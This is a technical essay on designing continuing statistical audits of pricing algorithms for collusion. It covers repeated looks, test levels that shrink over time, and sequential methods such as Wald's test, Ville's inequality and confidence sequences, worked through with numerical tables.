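Daily testing affects the two kinds of mistake differently. If one pass is enough to clear a seller, every extra look adds a chance of a false pass. The regulator could instead require several passes. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) shows that requiring significance at several looks allows a less strict threshold at each one. For example, over ten looks at α = 0.05, the expected number of false passes is at most 0.5, so the chance of five or more is at most 10 percent. But without an end date, a seller that crosses the boundary infinitely often will eventually reach any fixed number of passes.

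Repeated testing can also wrongly fail good sellers, because the published rule fails every seller that doesn't pass. In the five-price example, no pass is possible before round 15.2 million, so a perfectly competitive seller with one round per second would fail a daily test for almost six months. If a single failure counted as a violation, every seller would be in violation after the first day's test.

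A continuing audit therefore needs a third verdict for sellers with too little data. Munitions inspection during the Second World War, which Armitage worked on, had a similar option. Inspectors tested a small sample of fuses, passed or failed the batch if the result was clear, and otherwise tested more.

For pricing, the regulator can pass a seller if the estimate plus the margin is at most $2r$, as before, and fail it only if the estimate minus the margin is above $r$. If neither condition holds, the verdict is "undecided". The bound that Hartline and colleagues prove for overestimates then protects good sellers at every preset number of rounds, not only when the log is long. With $r=0.05$, the thresholds are as follows:

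| Rounds | Time at one round per second | Pass if the estimate is at most | Fail if the estimate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 days | no pass possible | 0.44 |
| 15.2 million | 6 months | 0 | 0.15 |
| 61 million | 1.9 years | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 244 million | 7.7 years | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The undecided range closes at 244 million rounds, the number the one-time test needs. After that, the passing and failing ranges overlap. An estimate in the overlap suggests a regret between $r$ and $2r$, where the audit has no guarantee, so the regulator must specify beforehand which verdict applies. Adding an undecided verdict does not solve the problem of repeated looks. A seller whose regret stays at $r$ now faces a growing risk of a false failure, just as a seller at $2r$ has a growing chance of a false pass.

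Someone must also bear the burden of proof while the audit is undecided. Hartline and colleagues place it on the seller and treat a failed audit as a violation in itself, with no inquiry into harm. Under that rule, an undecided seller would be in breach, so nobody could lawfully start using a new algorithm. If the regulator bore the whole burden, a colluding seller could stay undecided indefinitely by exploring very little.

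It seems better to split the burden between the seller and the regulator. The seller has to explore at the minimum rate and keep an honest log, or it fails the test at once. As long as it complies, the margin shrinks on a known schedule, and the regulator may punish it only after a "fail" on the evidence. The drawback for buyers is that a seller with a regret of 0.12, clearly above the bar of 0.10, could go almost four years without a verdict in the example.

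### A target that moves

In the clinical trials, the difference between the treatments is a fixed, unknown number, but in an audit, the average regret up to the current round changes as the seller learns or switches programs. A seller may have a regret of 0.12 at round 100 million and 0.04 at round 300 million, and it would be correct to fail the seller at the first round and pass it at the second. The regulator therefore has to count mistakes at each look by comparing the verdict with the regret at that time.

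The law of the iterated logarithm still applies, because it concerns the estimation errors, which average zero however the target moves. But which sellers benefit from it depends on the target. To obtain a false pass, a seller with a regret of 0.12 needs an underestimate equal to the margin plus 0.02. The margin shrinks with time but the 0.02 doesn't, so if the seller's regret stays at 0.12, its false passes eventually stop. Only a seller whose regret keeps returning very close to $2r$ can keep obtaining false passes indefinitely. The guarantee has to cover that seller too, and a firm that wants to collude as much as the audit permits has reason to keep its regret near $2r$.

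If the target is fixed, the regulator can combine the ranges from all earlier looks and keep only the values that lie in every one. But if the target drifts, an early range and a late one may both be right and have no value in common, so *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) advises against combining them. For the same reason, passing the test last year is not evidence about this year's prices.

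### Starting afresh each period

A regulator could avoid most of this by dividing time into periods of preset length, testing each period on its own data, and giving one verdict at the end of each.

Each period then keeps its full guarantee. The proof holds within a period even if the seller reacts to earlier verdicts, because the estimation errors still average zero given the past. The regulator also tests each period's regret separately, so a long clean record can't offset recent misconduct.

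Repeating the test at a constant level leaves the regulator with no useful bound on the probability of an error across all periods. If each test had a 0.05 probability of error, a seller with high regret would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false pass in ten periods, and a better than even chance in fourteen. A good seller would face the same risk of a false failure. These risks grow faster than in Pocock's trials because the periods share no data. If there is no last period and the error probability never falls, a mistake is certain to happen eventually.

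How much this matters depends on the consequences of a verdict. If a seller that fails is fined for that period only, a regulator may accept a test that wrongly fines no more than one good seller in twenty in any period. If one failure brings a permanent ban, or one pass brings permanent clearance, the relevant error is the lifetime error, which restarting the test does not control.

Restarting also throws away data. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* describes a similar reset, which can take an experimenter from a very precise estimate to "knowing almost nothing". At one round per second, a year has about 31.5 million rounds, which gives a margin of 0.07 in the five-price example. An annual audit could then maintain its guarantee for good sellers only with a target regret of about 0.14, and it would guarantee a failure only at a regret of 0.28. To keep the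 target of 0.05, the market would need nearly eight rounds per second, or each period would have to last 7.7 years.

A regulator that wants to start a new test each period and still limit the probability of ever making an error has to lower the test level from one period to the next, so that the error probabilities of all periods add up to no more than a chosen total.

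## Choosing test levels that shrink with time

In the last theorem of their 2024 paper, Hartline and colleagues lower the test level as the audit goes on. They do this for a single log that keeps growing, not for separate periods.

The idea has a precedent in general statistics. Naaman (2016), in *Almost sure hypothesis testing and a resolution of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, proposed replacing fixed levels such as 0.05 with levels that fall as the sample grows, and proved that, with probability one, such a sequence of tests makes only finitely many errors. Two-sided tests at a fixed level make infinitely many errors with positive probability. Naaman's results cover observations that are independent or whose dependence fades over time. Sellers that learn from one another may produce data that meet neither condition, so the pricing theorem relies on martingale differences.

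### The limit theorem

Write $\alpha_T$ for the test level at round $T$, and let

$$S_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1+1/m_t\right)^2,$$

where $m_t$ is again the smallest price probability in round $t$. This sum is the part of the error margin that depends on exploration. Hartline and colleagues let $\alpha_T$ fall in proportion to $1/T^2$ and prove two statements, both of which hold with probability one:

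- If the seller's calibrated regret tends to zero, and $S_T$ grows more slowly than $T^2/\ln T$, then the estimate plus the margin tends to zero.
- If the seller's plausible calibrated regret does not tend to zero, then neither does the estimate plus the margin.

A regulator could therefore lower the target regret level towards zero if it did so slowly enough. A seller with vanishing regret would pass every test after some point, while a seller whose plausible regret persisted would fail repeatedly.

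The theorem does not cover sellers whose true regret persists while their plausible regret vanishes. In the 2025 simulation by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers reached supracompetitive prices, and the regret of the seller with a unit cost of 0.1 did not vanish. When calculated with an assumed cost of 0.25, that seller's regret did vanish, apart from the loss due to exploration. If the regulator considers a cost of 0.25 plausible, this seller can pass however long the audit runs, and only better information about costs would help.

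### Why the errors stop

The proof uses the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the probabilities of a sequence of events add up to a finite number, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the sum equals the expected number of events that happen, and a count with a finite expectation is finite with probability one. The events don't have to be independent, which matters here because successive tests share nearly all their data.

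The first case is the underestimates that lead to false passes. With $\alpha_T$ in place of $\alpha$ in the margin $\delta^T$, the estimate falls below plausible regret by $\delta^T$ or more with probability at most $\alpha_T$. The sum of $1/T^2$ over all rounds is about 1.64, so the levels have a finite sum and the lemma applies. By the lemma, after some round the estimate plus the margin is never again below the seller's plausible regret, so it can tend to zero only if plausible regret does.

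For the other statement, fix any small amount $\varepsilon$. By Azuma's inequality and the union bound, the probability that the estimate exceeds the seller's true regret by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$k^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2T^2}{2k^2\bar p^2S_T}\right).$$

The exploration condition makes $T^2/S_T$ grow faster than $\ln T$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the exponent therefore eventually exceeds $2\ln T$ in size, and the probability falls below $1/T^2$. By the lemma, overestimates of this size also eventually stop. Since this is true for $\varepsilon=0.1$, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, the estimate tends to zero whenever true regret does.

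The margin also has to shrink to zero as $T$ grows. It is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(2k^2/\alpha_T)\,S_T/T^2}$. If the test levels $\alpha_T$ are proportional to $1/T^2$, the logarithm grows like $2\ln T$, while $S_T/T^2$ shrinks faster than $1/\ln T$, so the margin tends to zero.

Shrinking the test level over time removes the problem that the law of the iterated logarithm creates for repeated tests. At a level of $1/T^2$, even a tight margin would allow for an error of about $\sqrt{4\ln T}$ standard errors. After a billion rounds, that is 9.1 standard errors, far above the 2.46 that the accumulated error keeps reaching.

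### Levels that fall too slowly or too fast

The proof also works for other levels, as long as their sum is finite and the margin still vanishes. Any level $T^{-p}$ with $p>1$ meets both conditions, such as $T^{-1.1}$ or $T^{-10}$. The level $1/T$ does not, because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit.

Whether errors would continue at such levels depends on the data each test uses. If the regulator starts afresh each period, and the test in period $n$ has an error probability of exactly $1/n$, independently of the others, then infinitely many errors occur with probability 1, by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. On a growing log, successive tests share most of their data, and a tight margin at level $1/T$ would still allow for about $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ standard errors, which is more than the law of the iterated logarithm requires for errors to stop eventually. The levels must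 therefore have a finite sum when periods are tested separately, but on a growing log that condition only makes the result easier to prove.

Even with separate periods, the failure can take a long time to appear. If the level in period $n$ is $0.05/n$, the levels of the first thousand periods add up to only 0.37.

Levels that fall exponentially cause the opposite problem. With constant exploration, $S_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the margin shrinks to zero only if $\ln(1/\alpha_T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. In the five-price example, if the level starts at 0.05 and the regulator halves it every 693,000 rounds (about every eight days at one round per second), then $\ln(1/\alpha_T)$ grows by one every million rounds and the margin never falls below 0.148. A seller needs an estimate plus margin of at most 0.10 to pass, so the regulator avoids false passes only because no seller ever passes.

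### From finitely many errors to a bound on any error

The theorem guarantees that wrong verdicts eventually stop, but it does not limit how long that takes. The condition that the level shrink "in proportion to $1/T^2$" allows any constant and does not restrict the early rounds. A regulator could use a level of 0.5 for the first 1.4 billion rounds and $10^{18}/T^2$ afterwards, and the theorem would still apply. At one round per second, the level would stay at 0.5, no better than a coin flip, for about 45 years.

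The regulator never knows whether it has already issued its last wrong verdict, because another mistake can follow any finite run of correct ones. Knowing that the errors will eventually stop therefore doesn't help a court that must decide today whether to punish a seller.

The remedy is to fix the constant. Let

$$\alpha_t=\frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2t^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14… and not a price probability. Since $\sum_t 1/t^2=\pi^2/6$, these levels add up to exactly $\alpha$. Write $\tilde R^t$ for the estimate at round $t$ and $R_*^t$ for plausible calibrated regret. The union bound then gives

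$$P\left(\tilde R^t+\delta^t<R_*^t\ \text{for some}\ t\ge1\right)\le\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\alpha_t=\alpha.$$

This time-uniform guarantee follows from the inequality in Hartline and colleagues' proof and the new constant, though they do not state it. A false pass requires an underestimate larger than the margin, so the probability of ever giving a false pass is at most $\alpha$, however often the regulator looks and however the seller's regret changes between looks. If the audit has an "undecided" verdict, the probability of ever giving a false failure is at most $\alpha/2$, because the proof for overestimates can use the seller's one true cost instead of covering both ends of the cost range.

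The Borel–Cantelli argument still applies, so the errors also stop eventually. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (2026) combines the two in the same way, with error probabilities that sum to at most $\alpha$ over all sample sizes.

As with the one-time test, the regulator should calculate the margin from minimum exploration probabilities that it sets beforehand.

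### What the guarantee costs

The test level enters the margin only through a logarithm, so very strict levels are affordable. In the five-price example, the margin reaches $r/2=0.025$, the value that protects good sellers, when

$$T=35.28\ \text{million}\times\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha_T}.$$

For a single test at level 0.05, the logarithm is 6.91 and $T$ is 244 million rounds. If the regulator tests after every round, the logarithm becomes $7.41+2\ln T$, and solving for $T$ gives about 1.76 billion rounds. The test level at that point is about $10^{-20}$, but the audit takes only 7.2 times as many rounds as a single test.

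No seller can pass the tests before round 97 million, because the margin is above 0.10 until then. The regulator was willing to accept a 5 percent chance of a false pass, but it has used almost all of that allowance on those rounds, since the levels of all later rounds add up to only about $3\times10^{-10}$.

A regulator that tests less often can use higher levels. Suppose it tests only at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gives the $n$-th test the level $6\alpha/(\pi^2n^2)$. The 28th test, at round 268 million, comes too early for the margin to have reached 0.025. The 29th comes at round 537 million. At its level the logarithm is 14.1, and the margin reaches 0.025 after 499 million rounds. The table compares several schedules. Its figures follow from the published margin formula, but Hartline and colleagues do not make this comparison. In every row except the first, the levels add up to at most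 0.05 over the whole audit.

| When the regulator tests | Rounds until a test has a margin of 0.025 | Years at one round per second | Level of that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 244 million | 7.7 | 0.05 |
| At 45 million rounds, then at every doubling | 360 million | 11.4 | 0.0019 |
| At round 2, then at every doubling | 537 million | 17 | 0.000036 |
| Whenever the log has grown by 10% | 656 million | 21 | $7\times10^{-7}$ |
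| Every day | 915 million | 29 | $3\times10^{-10}$ |
| Every round | 1.76 billion | 56 | $10^{-20}$ |

Spacing the tests by a constant factor is an old technique. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* describes how mathematicians split time into such blocks to prove the law of the iterated logarithm. *Time-Uniform Confidence Spheres for Means of Random Vectors* (2023) divides its error probability among growing blocks with the same weights, $6/\pi^2$ times $1,\tfrac14,\tfrac19$ and so on, and notes that any weights that sum to at most one would work.

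With doubling, the margin shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln\ln T/T}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ for a test in every round. The first rate is not better for every purpose. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) finds that bounds with the iterated logarithm tend to be looser at realistic sample sizes. However, those bounds have to hold at every moment, while a regulator who tests at doublings gives no verdict in between. The next section covers sharper bounds that hold at every moment.

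The starting date matters almost as much as the spacing. A regulator that waits until round 45 million to run its first test can give that test a level of 0.03, which is 61 percent of the total. The margin is then 0.060, so a seller passes with an estimate of at most 0.040 and fails with one above 0.110. The first verdict comes after 17 months. The fourth, at 360 million rounds, gives good sellers the full protection of the one-time test. Reaching that protection takes about one and a half times as long as a single test, and the audit can then continue forever.

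A regulator could run its first test at round 261 million, only 7 percent later than the one-time test, and still have enough error probability left for tests at every later doubling. But it would give no verdict for more than eight years, even on a seller with very high regret. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives the general reason for this trade-off. The total error cannot exceed $\alpha$, so a bound that is tighter later must be looser early on.

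The schedule that starts at 45 million rounds seems a good compromise for a first clearance. Its weakness is that later tests are far apart. The test after the one at round 360 million comes at round 720 million, more than 11 years later. Testing whenever the log has grown by 10 percent shortens that wait but has a moderate drawback. Either way, if a seller starts to collude after passing a test, a long gap before the next test delays detection.

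### Separate periods and recycled levels

Shrinking levels also work for a regulator that starts a new log each period. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, solve the same problem for control software. They train a new version of a controller in simulation and deploy it only if records from the current version show that the new one would be safe. With a constant level per test, their bound on the chance of ever deploying an unsafe version would eventually exceed one. They therefore divide a total error probability into shares of $\tfrac12,\tfrac16,\tfrac1{12}$ and so on, which add up to one.

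If a regulator used these shares with $\alpha=0.05$, the first period of the five-price audit would need 268 million rounds, the tenth 410 million and the hundredth 569 million. The periods lengthen slowly because the number of rounds again depends on the logarithm of the test level.

Tangri and Calliess avoid much of that growth by recycling. When a new version passes, they transfer the level of its test to the next test. If the version was safe, the test could not have wrongly passed an unsafe one, so it did not use up its share of the error probability. After a long run of passes, the level of each new test settles at about 65 percent of the total instead of falling to zero.

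Recycling levels for sellers that keep passing is not justified if a seller can react during the test. Tangri and Calliess freeze each version before testing it, so its safety does not depend on how the test is going. A seller's regret in a period, however, depends on the prices it charges in that period. If the seller knows its demand better than the regulator does and can tell when the estimate is far too low, it can collude only in those periods and compete in the others. Each period carries some chance of a false pass, and the honest passes give the seller recycled levels, so the error probabilities can add up to more than $\alpha$. With levels fixed in advance, the chance of a false pass under this strategy is at most $\alpha$, because the union bound holds whichever periods the seller picks.

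### Exploring less over time

A regulator that wants to lower the target regret level towards zero must also let exploration decline. Hartline and colleagues do not work out this trade-off, but the margin formula and the bound they prove on the cost of random prices determine how fast exploration may decline.

Suppose the minimum exploration probability in round $t$ is $m\,t^{-a}$, for some constants $m$ and $a$. For large $T$,

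$$S_T\approx\frac{T^{1+2a}}{(1+2a)\,m^2},$$

and therefore

$$\delta^T\approx\frac{k\bar p}{m}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha_T)}{1+2a}}\;T^{\,a-1/2}.$$

The margin vanishes only if $a$ is less than 1/2. At $a=1/2$ the powers of $T$ cancel, and the margin grows slowly if the test levels shrink. The theorem's condition on $S_T$ excludes the same cases.

With a top price of 1, a round with a random price costs the seller at most 1. The average regret from random prices over $T$ rounds is therefore at most about

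$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}k\,m\,t^{-a}\approx\frac{k\,m}{1-a}\,T^{-a}.$$

A faster decline reduces this cost but makes the margin shrink more slowly. The slower of these two rates determines how low the target can go. The two rates are equal when $a=1/2-a$, which gives $a=1/4$.

| Exploration falls as | Regret from random prices | Error margin, without logarithms | Data needed to halve both |
|---|---|---|---|
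| constant | does not shrink | $T^{-1/2}$ | impossible |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| $t^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ | does not shrink | impossible |

The third row corresponds to the variant of Exp3 that Hartline describes, whose exploration falls with the cube root of the number of rounds. A seller that explored at that rate would meet the theorem's condition without adding random prices. It would still have to wait 64 times as long each time the margin is halved.

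In 2025, Hartline and colleagues proved that their original estimate approaches true regret if the smallest exploration probability up to round $T$ falls more slowly than $T^{-1/4}$. This is the same exponent as in the balanced schedule, but for a different reason, and their own argument supports a weaker condition. Write $m$ for that smallest probability. Azuma's inequality limits the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ to

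$$2k^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2T}{2k^2\bar p^2(1+1/m)^2}\right),$$

which tends to zero whenever $m$ falls more slowly than $T^{-1/2}$. (The published proof has $m+1$ in place of $1+1/m$ in the final line, apparently by mistake.) Exploration at exactly $t^{-1/4}$ therefore misses the stated condition, yet the estimate still approaches true regret.

That result concerns the chance of an error in any given round. The 2024 theorem ensures that errors eventually stop, which requires $m$ to fall more slowly than $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$. The two conditions differ only by a logarithmic factor, and $t^{-1/4}$ falls much more slowly than either requires. The reason to choose $a=1/4$ is the cost to sellers.

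### How quickly the target can fall

The regulator can choose the test level and the target regret level together. For a good seller to pass at round $T$ with high probability, its own regret plus the regret from random prices must be at most the target $r_T$, and the margin must be at most $r_T/2$. With $a=1/4$, the target can shrink at a rate of about $T^{-1/4}$, as long as the algorithm's own regret shrinks at least that fast. Halving the target takes 16 times as many rounds, or slightly more when the logarithm is included.

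In the five-price market, take a seller with no regret of its own and a regulator that tests at every doubling from round 2. The best constant $m$ is about 2.6, with exploration capped at uniform random prices in the earliest rounds. The lowest target that the seller is sure to meet is then about $17\,T^{-1/4}$:

| Target regret level | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 850 million |
| 0.05 | 14 billion |
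| 0.025 | 220 billion |

These numbers are the sizes at which the margin and the exploration cost both fit the target. The actual tests would take place at the next doubling.

The 14 billion rounds required for a target of 0.05 are far more than the 537 million in the earlier comparison. The earlier figure used a constant exploration probability of 0.05 and left out the regret from exploration, which is bounded by 0.25. Reducing the constant probability to 0.01 lowers this bound to 0.05 but requires about 12 billion rounds. Exploration that declines over time therefore needs only slightly more rounds at this target, and it lets the regulator lower the target later.

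Making the test levels stricter adds far fewer rounds than lowering the target. For a test that needs 14 billion rounds, dividing every test level by 100 would add about a third to that number, while halving the target would multiply it by 16. A regulator with limited data should therefore raise the target before accepting a higher chance of error.

Under a falling target, older sellers also face a stricter rule than newer ones. A firm with 850 million rounds in its log would face a target of 0.10, while an older rival with 220 billion would face 0.025. The older firm could escape the stricter rule by moving its sales to a new subsidiary with an empty log, unless the regulator carried the old log over. A regulator that preferred equal treatment could set a common target for all sellers, but the test would then take longer to reach a decision on new ones.

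The amount of collusion the theorem can detect in practice depends on how much random prices actually cost. The target has to fall to about 0.0095 to catch the seller with private information in the two-seller market. Under the worst-case bound, in which every random price costs 1, the target reaches that level after about 11 trillion rounds, or about 340 years even at a thousand rounds per second.

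In the earlier five-price example from that market, a random price cost the competitive seller only 0.069 on average. If the regulator knew this and set the exploration schedule to match, the audit would need about 50 billion rounds, or roughly 20 months at a thousand rounds per second. But the regulator would have to know this cost before the audit began, and a schedule based on too low a figure would make competitive sellers fail the audit.

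## Sequential tests that remain valid at every moment

A regulator can limit the overall chance of error by using a smaller significance level for each successive test, so that the error probabilities of all the tests add up to no more than a set limit. This wastes data when the regulator tests after every round, because consecutive tests use almost the same log and tend to be wrong together. Sequential methods avoid this waste by treating the growing log as a single random path and limiting the chance that it ever crosses a boundary.

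### Wald's test and tests of power one

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.6. After each toss, the tester multiplies a running ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for heads or by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for tails. The ratio measures how many times more likely the tosses are under 0.6 than under 0.5. The tester decides for 0.6 if the ratio reaches 19, decides for 0.5 if it falls to 1/19, and otherwise keeps tossing. Whichever probability is true, the chance of a wrong decision is about 5 percent. The test takes about 135 tosses on average, roughly half the 265 that a fixed-length test needs for the same error rates.

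Wald's test works best when one of the two probabilities is right. If the coin lands heads 52 percent of the time, the ratio tends to fall and the tester will probably call the coin fair.

In the late 1960s, Darling and Robbins developed tests of power one, which stop only to reject a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the test stops with probability at most α. If it is false, the test is certain to stop eventually, however small the deviation.

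A regulator can run two such tests on the same seller. The seller fails if the first test rejects the hypothesis that its regret is at most $r$, and passes if the second rejects the hypothesis that its plausible regret is above $2r$. Until one of the tests rejects its hypothesis, the result is undecided.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Modern sequential tests are easiest to understand as bets. Suppose someone doubts that a coin is fair. She starts with one dollar and, before every toss, bets a fifth of her current wealth on heads at even odds. Heads then multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8, the same factors as in Wald's ratio. If the coin is fair, her expected wealth after the next toss equals her current wealth, whatever has happened so far.

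A process with this property is a martingale. If the expected next value may also be lower than the current one, it is a supermartingale. The sceptic never bets more than she has, so her wealth also never falls below zero. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that a nonnegative supermartingale $M_t$ that starts at 1 satisfies

$$P\left(M_t\ge \frac1\alpha\ \text{for some}\ t\right)\le\alpha .$$

To prove this, suppose the sceptic stops betting when her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ or after $n$ tosses, whichever comes first. Stopping early cannot make a fair or unfavourable game profitable, so her expected final wealth is at most 1. It is also at least $1/\alpha$ times the probability that she reached $1/\alpha$, because her wealth is never negative. That probability is therefore at most $\alpha$. This bound holds for every $n$, so it also holds without any limit on the number of tosses.

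With α = 0.05, the sceptic may declare the coin unfair once she has 20 dollars, and she can check after every toss. If 60 percent of tosses land heads, she has 7.49 dollars after 100 tosses and 20.50 after 150. But if only 52 percent land heads, she loses nearly everything, because betting a fifth of her wealth on each toss is too much for such a small advantage.

She can avoid choosing a single stake by splitting her dollar equally among many bettors, one for each possible probability of heads, who each bet as if that probability were correct. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, their combined wealth is

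$$\frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{h}} .$$

The group's wealth is still a nonnegative martingale if the coin is fair, so Ville's inequality applies. At 60 percent heads, the group reaches 20 dollars after about 280 tosses, compared with about 150 for the single bettor. At 52 percent, the group takes about 9,200 tosses, whereas the single bettor would almost certainly have gone broke. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures, and Darling and Robbins used it to build tests of power one.

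The same bets produce a confidence sequence. The sceptic runs a separate game against each possible probability of heads and keeps those against which she has not yet made 20 dollars. With probability at least 95 percent, she never rejects the true probability. After 180 heads in 300 tosses, her interval runs from 0.50 to 0.69, while an ordinary 95 percent interval, valid for only one look at the data, runs from 0.54 to 0.66. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* finds that one of its bounds gives an interval at most twice as wide as the ordinary one over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

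A hypothesis such as "the coin lands heads at most half the time" allows many different coins, and a bet may be fair for one and unfavourable for another. An e-process is a record of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under every possibility the hypothesis allows, no matter when the tester stops. Ville's inequality therefore lets the tester reject the hypothesis once the e-process reaches $1/\alpha$.

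### Building the continuing audit

No published paper appears to have applied these tools to regret audits. The audit below combines Hartline and colleagues' regret estimate with published sequential bounds, and its figures are calculated from the two.

The regulator starts with one price $p$ and one possible substitute $q$. In each round, the estimated gain from the substitution differs from the true gain by an error $z_t$ with an average of zero given the past. Because the error cannot exceed $b_t=\bar p(1+1/m_t)$ in size, the regulator can treat it like a coin toss. For any stake $\lambda$, a standard inequality by Hoeffding shows that

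$$\exp\left(\lambda Z_T-\tfrac12\lambda^2V_T\right),\qquad Z_T=\sum_{t\le T}z_t,\quad V_T=\sum_{t\le T}b_t^2,$$

is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1.

A single stake gives a boundary for $Z_T$ that rises in a straight line. The resulting limit on the average error, $Z_T/T$, never shrinks to zero, so a regulator that used it could never estimate regret precisely. As with the coin, the remedy is to mix many stakes. If the regulator weights the stakes by a normal distribution centred on zero, the mixture can be calculated exactly, and Ville's inequality gives

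$$|Z_T|<\sqrt{(V_T+\rho)\,\ln\frac{V_T+\rho}{\rho\,a^2}}\quad\text{for all }T$$

with probability at least $1-a$. The regulator chooses $\rho$ in advance, which determines when the boundary is tightest.

The regulator then repeats this for every pair of prices at the lowest and highest costs it considers possible. Five price levels give 25 pairs, and two costs per pair give 50 boundaries. Each boundary gets an error probability of $a=\alpha/50$, or 0.001 when α is 0.05. With probability at least 95 percent, no accumulated error ever crosses its boundary. As in the original proof, errors at costs in between then stay within the boundaries too.

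To get the margin for total regret, the regulator multiplies the boundary by the number of prices and divides by the number of rounds:

$$\delta_T=\frac kT\sqrt{(V_T+\rho)\,\ln\frac{V_T+\rho}{\rho\,a^2}} .$$

After every round, the test recomputes the estimate and the margin and applies the same three-verdict rule as before. The verdict is pass if the estimate plus the margin is at most $2r$, fail if the estimate minus the margin is above $r$, and undecided otherwise.

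As long as no error crosses its boundary, the regulator never passes a seller whose plausible regret to date is above $2r$ and never fails one whose true regret to date is at most $r$. The probability of any such mistake over the whole audit is therefore at most 5 percent. The regulator can publish each verdict immediately, stop the audit and resume it later, or look more closely at a suspicious seller without weakening this guarantee.

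### What the guarantee assumes

As in the one-time test, the seller must draw its prices from the logged probabilities. In a one-time audit, the seller can hand over the whole log at the end, but a continuing audit works better if the seller commits to each round's probabilities before drawing the price. Otherwise, a seller that already knows its sales could adjust the record before the next verdict.

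Demand can be adversarial. It may follow no stable pattern, and buyers and rivals may react to everything that happened in earlier rounds, because the proof relies only on the randomness of the seller's own draw. But the quantity that would sell at each price must be fixed before that draw.

This condition can fail when a rival sees a price cut and matches it within the same round. The log then records the seller's sales after the match, so undercutting looks less profitable than it would be if the rival's price stayed fixed. Two colluding sellers could pass the audit because they retaliate so quickly. The regulator therefore has to define rounds short enough that rivals cannot react within them.

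The seller must also fix the exploration probabilities before each draw, but it may base them on past sales. This removes the small gap in the proof of the one-time test. In the sequential version, $V_T$ grows in each round by that round's limit. If a seller explores less, its margin shrinks more slowly.

Sequential methods keep the original test's assumptions about costs and quantities. They still require a constant unit cost, so the results of an audit that needs many years of data remain weakly supported.

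### The price of continuous validity

In the five-price example, the one-time test needs 244 million rounds to reach the margin of 0.025 that protects good sellers. The continuing audit needs 312 million, only 28 percent more, if the regulator chooses $\rho$ for this margin. The choice of $\rho$ need not be exact. If the regulator plans for an audit ten times too short, it needs about 8 percent more data than with the best $\rho$, and if it plans for one ten times too long, it needs about a third more.

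*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* also gives a formula that needs no such choice. If errors never exceed 1 in size, their average after $t$ rounds stays below

$$1.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t)+0.72\ln(10.4/a)}{t}}$$

at all times with probability at least $1-a$. Scaled to the pricing errors, this formula requires 494 million rounds, about twice as many as a single test. It shrinks at the fastest rate that the law of the iterated logarithm allows. But the paper recommends it only when a simple formula is essential, because mixtures are usually tighter in practice.

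Like the published margin, both boundaries charge for the largest possible error in every round, although such errors are rare. With an exploration probability of 0.05, that error is 21 and its square is 441. With a top price of 1, the variance of the error for replacing $p$ with $q$ is at most

$$\frac{\pi^t(p)^2}{\pi^t(q)}+\pi^t(p).$$

The variance grows in proportion to $1/\pi$, while the squared limit grows in proportion to $1/\pi^2$. If the algorithm posts $p$ with probability 0.8 and $q$ with probability 0.05, the variance is at most 13.6.

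The regulator doesn't have to estimate this limit, because it can calculate it from the logged probabilities before each draw. It then needs a bet whose cost depends on the variance. One option is

$$\exp\left(\lambda Z_T-\frac{e^{b\lambda}-b\lambda-1}{b^2}\,V_T\right),$$

where $V_T$ is now the sum of the variance limits and $b$ is the largest possible error in any round. This is also a supermartingale. For small stakes, the fraction is close to $\lambda^2/2$, so the boundary has nearly the same form as before, but with 13.6 per round in place of 441. The margin reaches 0.025 after about 10 million rounds.

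Giving each pair of prices its own margin further reduces the number of rounds required. An algorithm can give only one price a probability of 0.8, but the original proof multiplies the worst pair's margin by the number of prices, as if all five could have large errors at once. If $p$ and $q$ each have a probability of 0.05, the variance limit for that pair is only 0.1. Adding up the largest margin for each price, whichever price the algorithm favours in each round, reduces the requirement to about 2 million rounds.

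| Method | Rounds until the margin is 0.025 | Time at one round per second |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, published margin | 244 million | 7.7 years |
| Verdict every round, levels falling as $1/t^2$ | 1.76 billion | 56 years |
| Verdict every round, simple formula | 494 million | 16 years |
| Verdict every round, mixture | 312 million | 9.9 years |
| Mixture with variance limits | about 10 million | 4 months |
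| Mixture with variance limits and a margin for each pair | about 2 million | 23 days |

With the same refinements, a one-time test would need about 1.6 million rounds, so continuous validity still requires about 28 percent more rounds. But the combined audit needs less than a hundredth of the data that the published test does. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues listed how to reduce the sample size as an open question.

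The refined audit would also fail bad sellers much sooner. A seller whose plausible regret stays at 0.12 would fail within about 12 days, compared with almost four years under the published margin, except in the 5 percent of cases where an error crosses its boundary.

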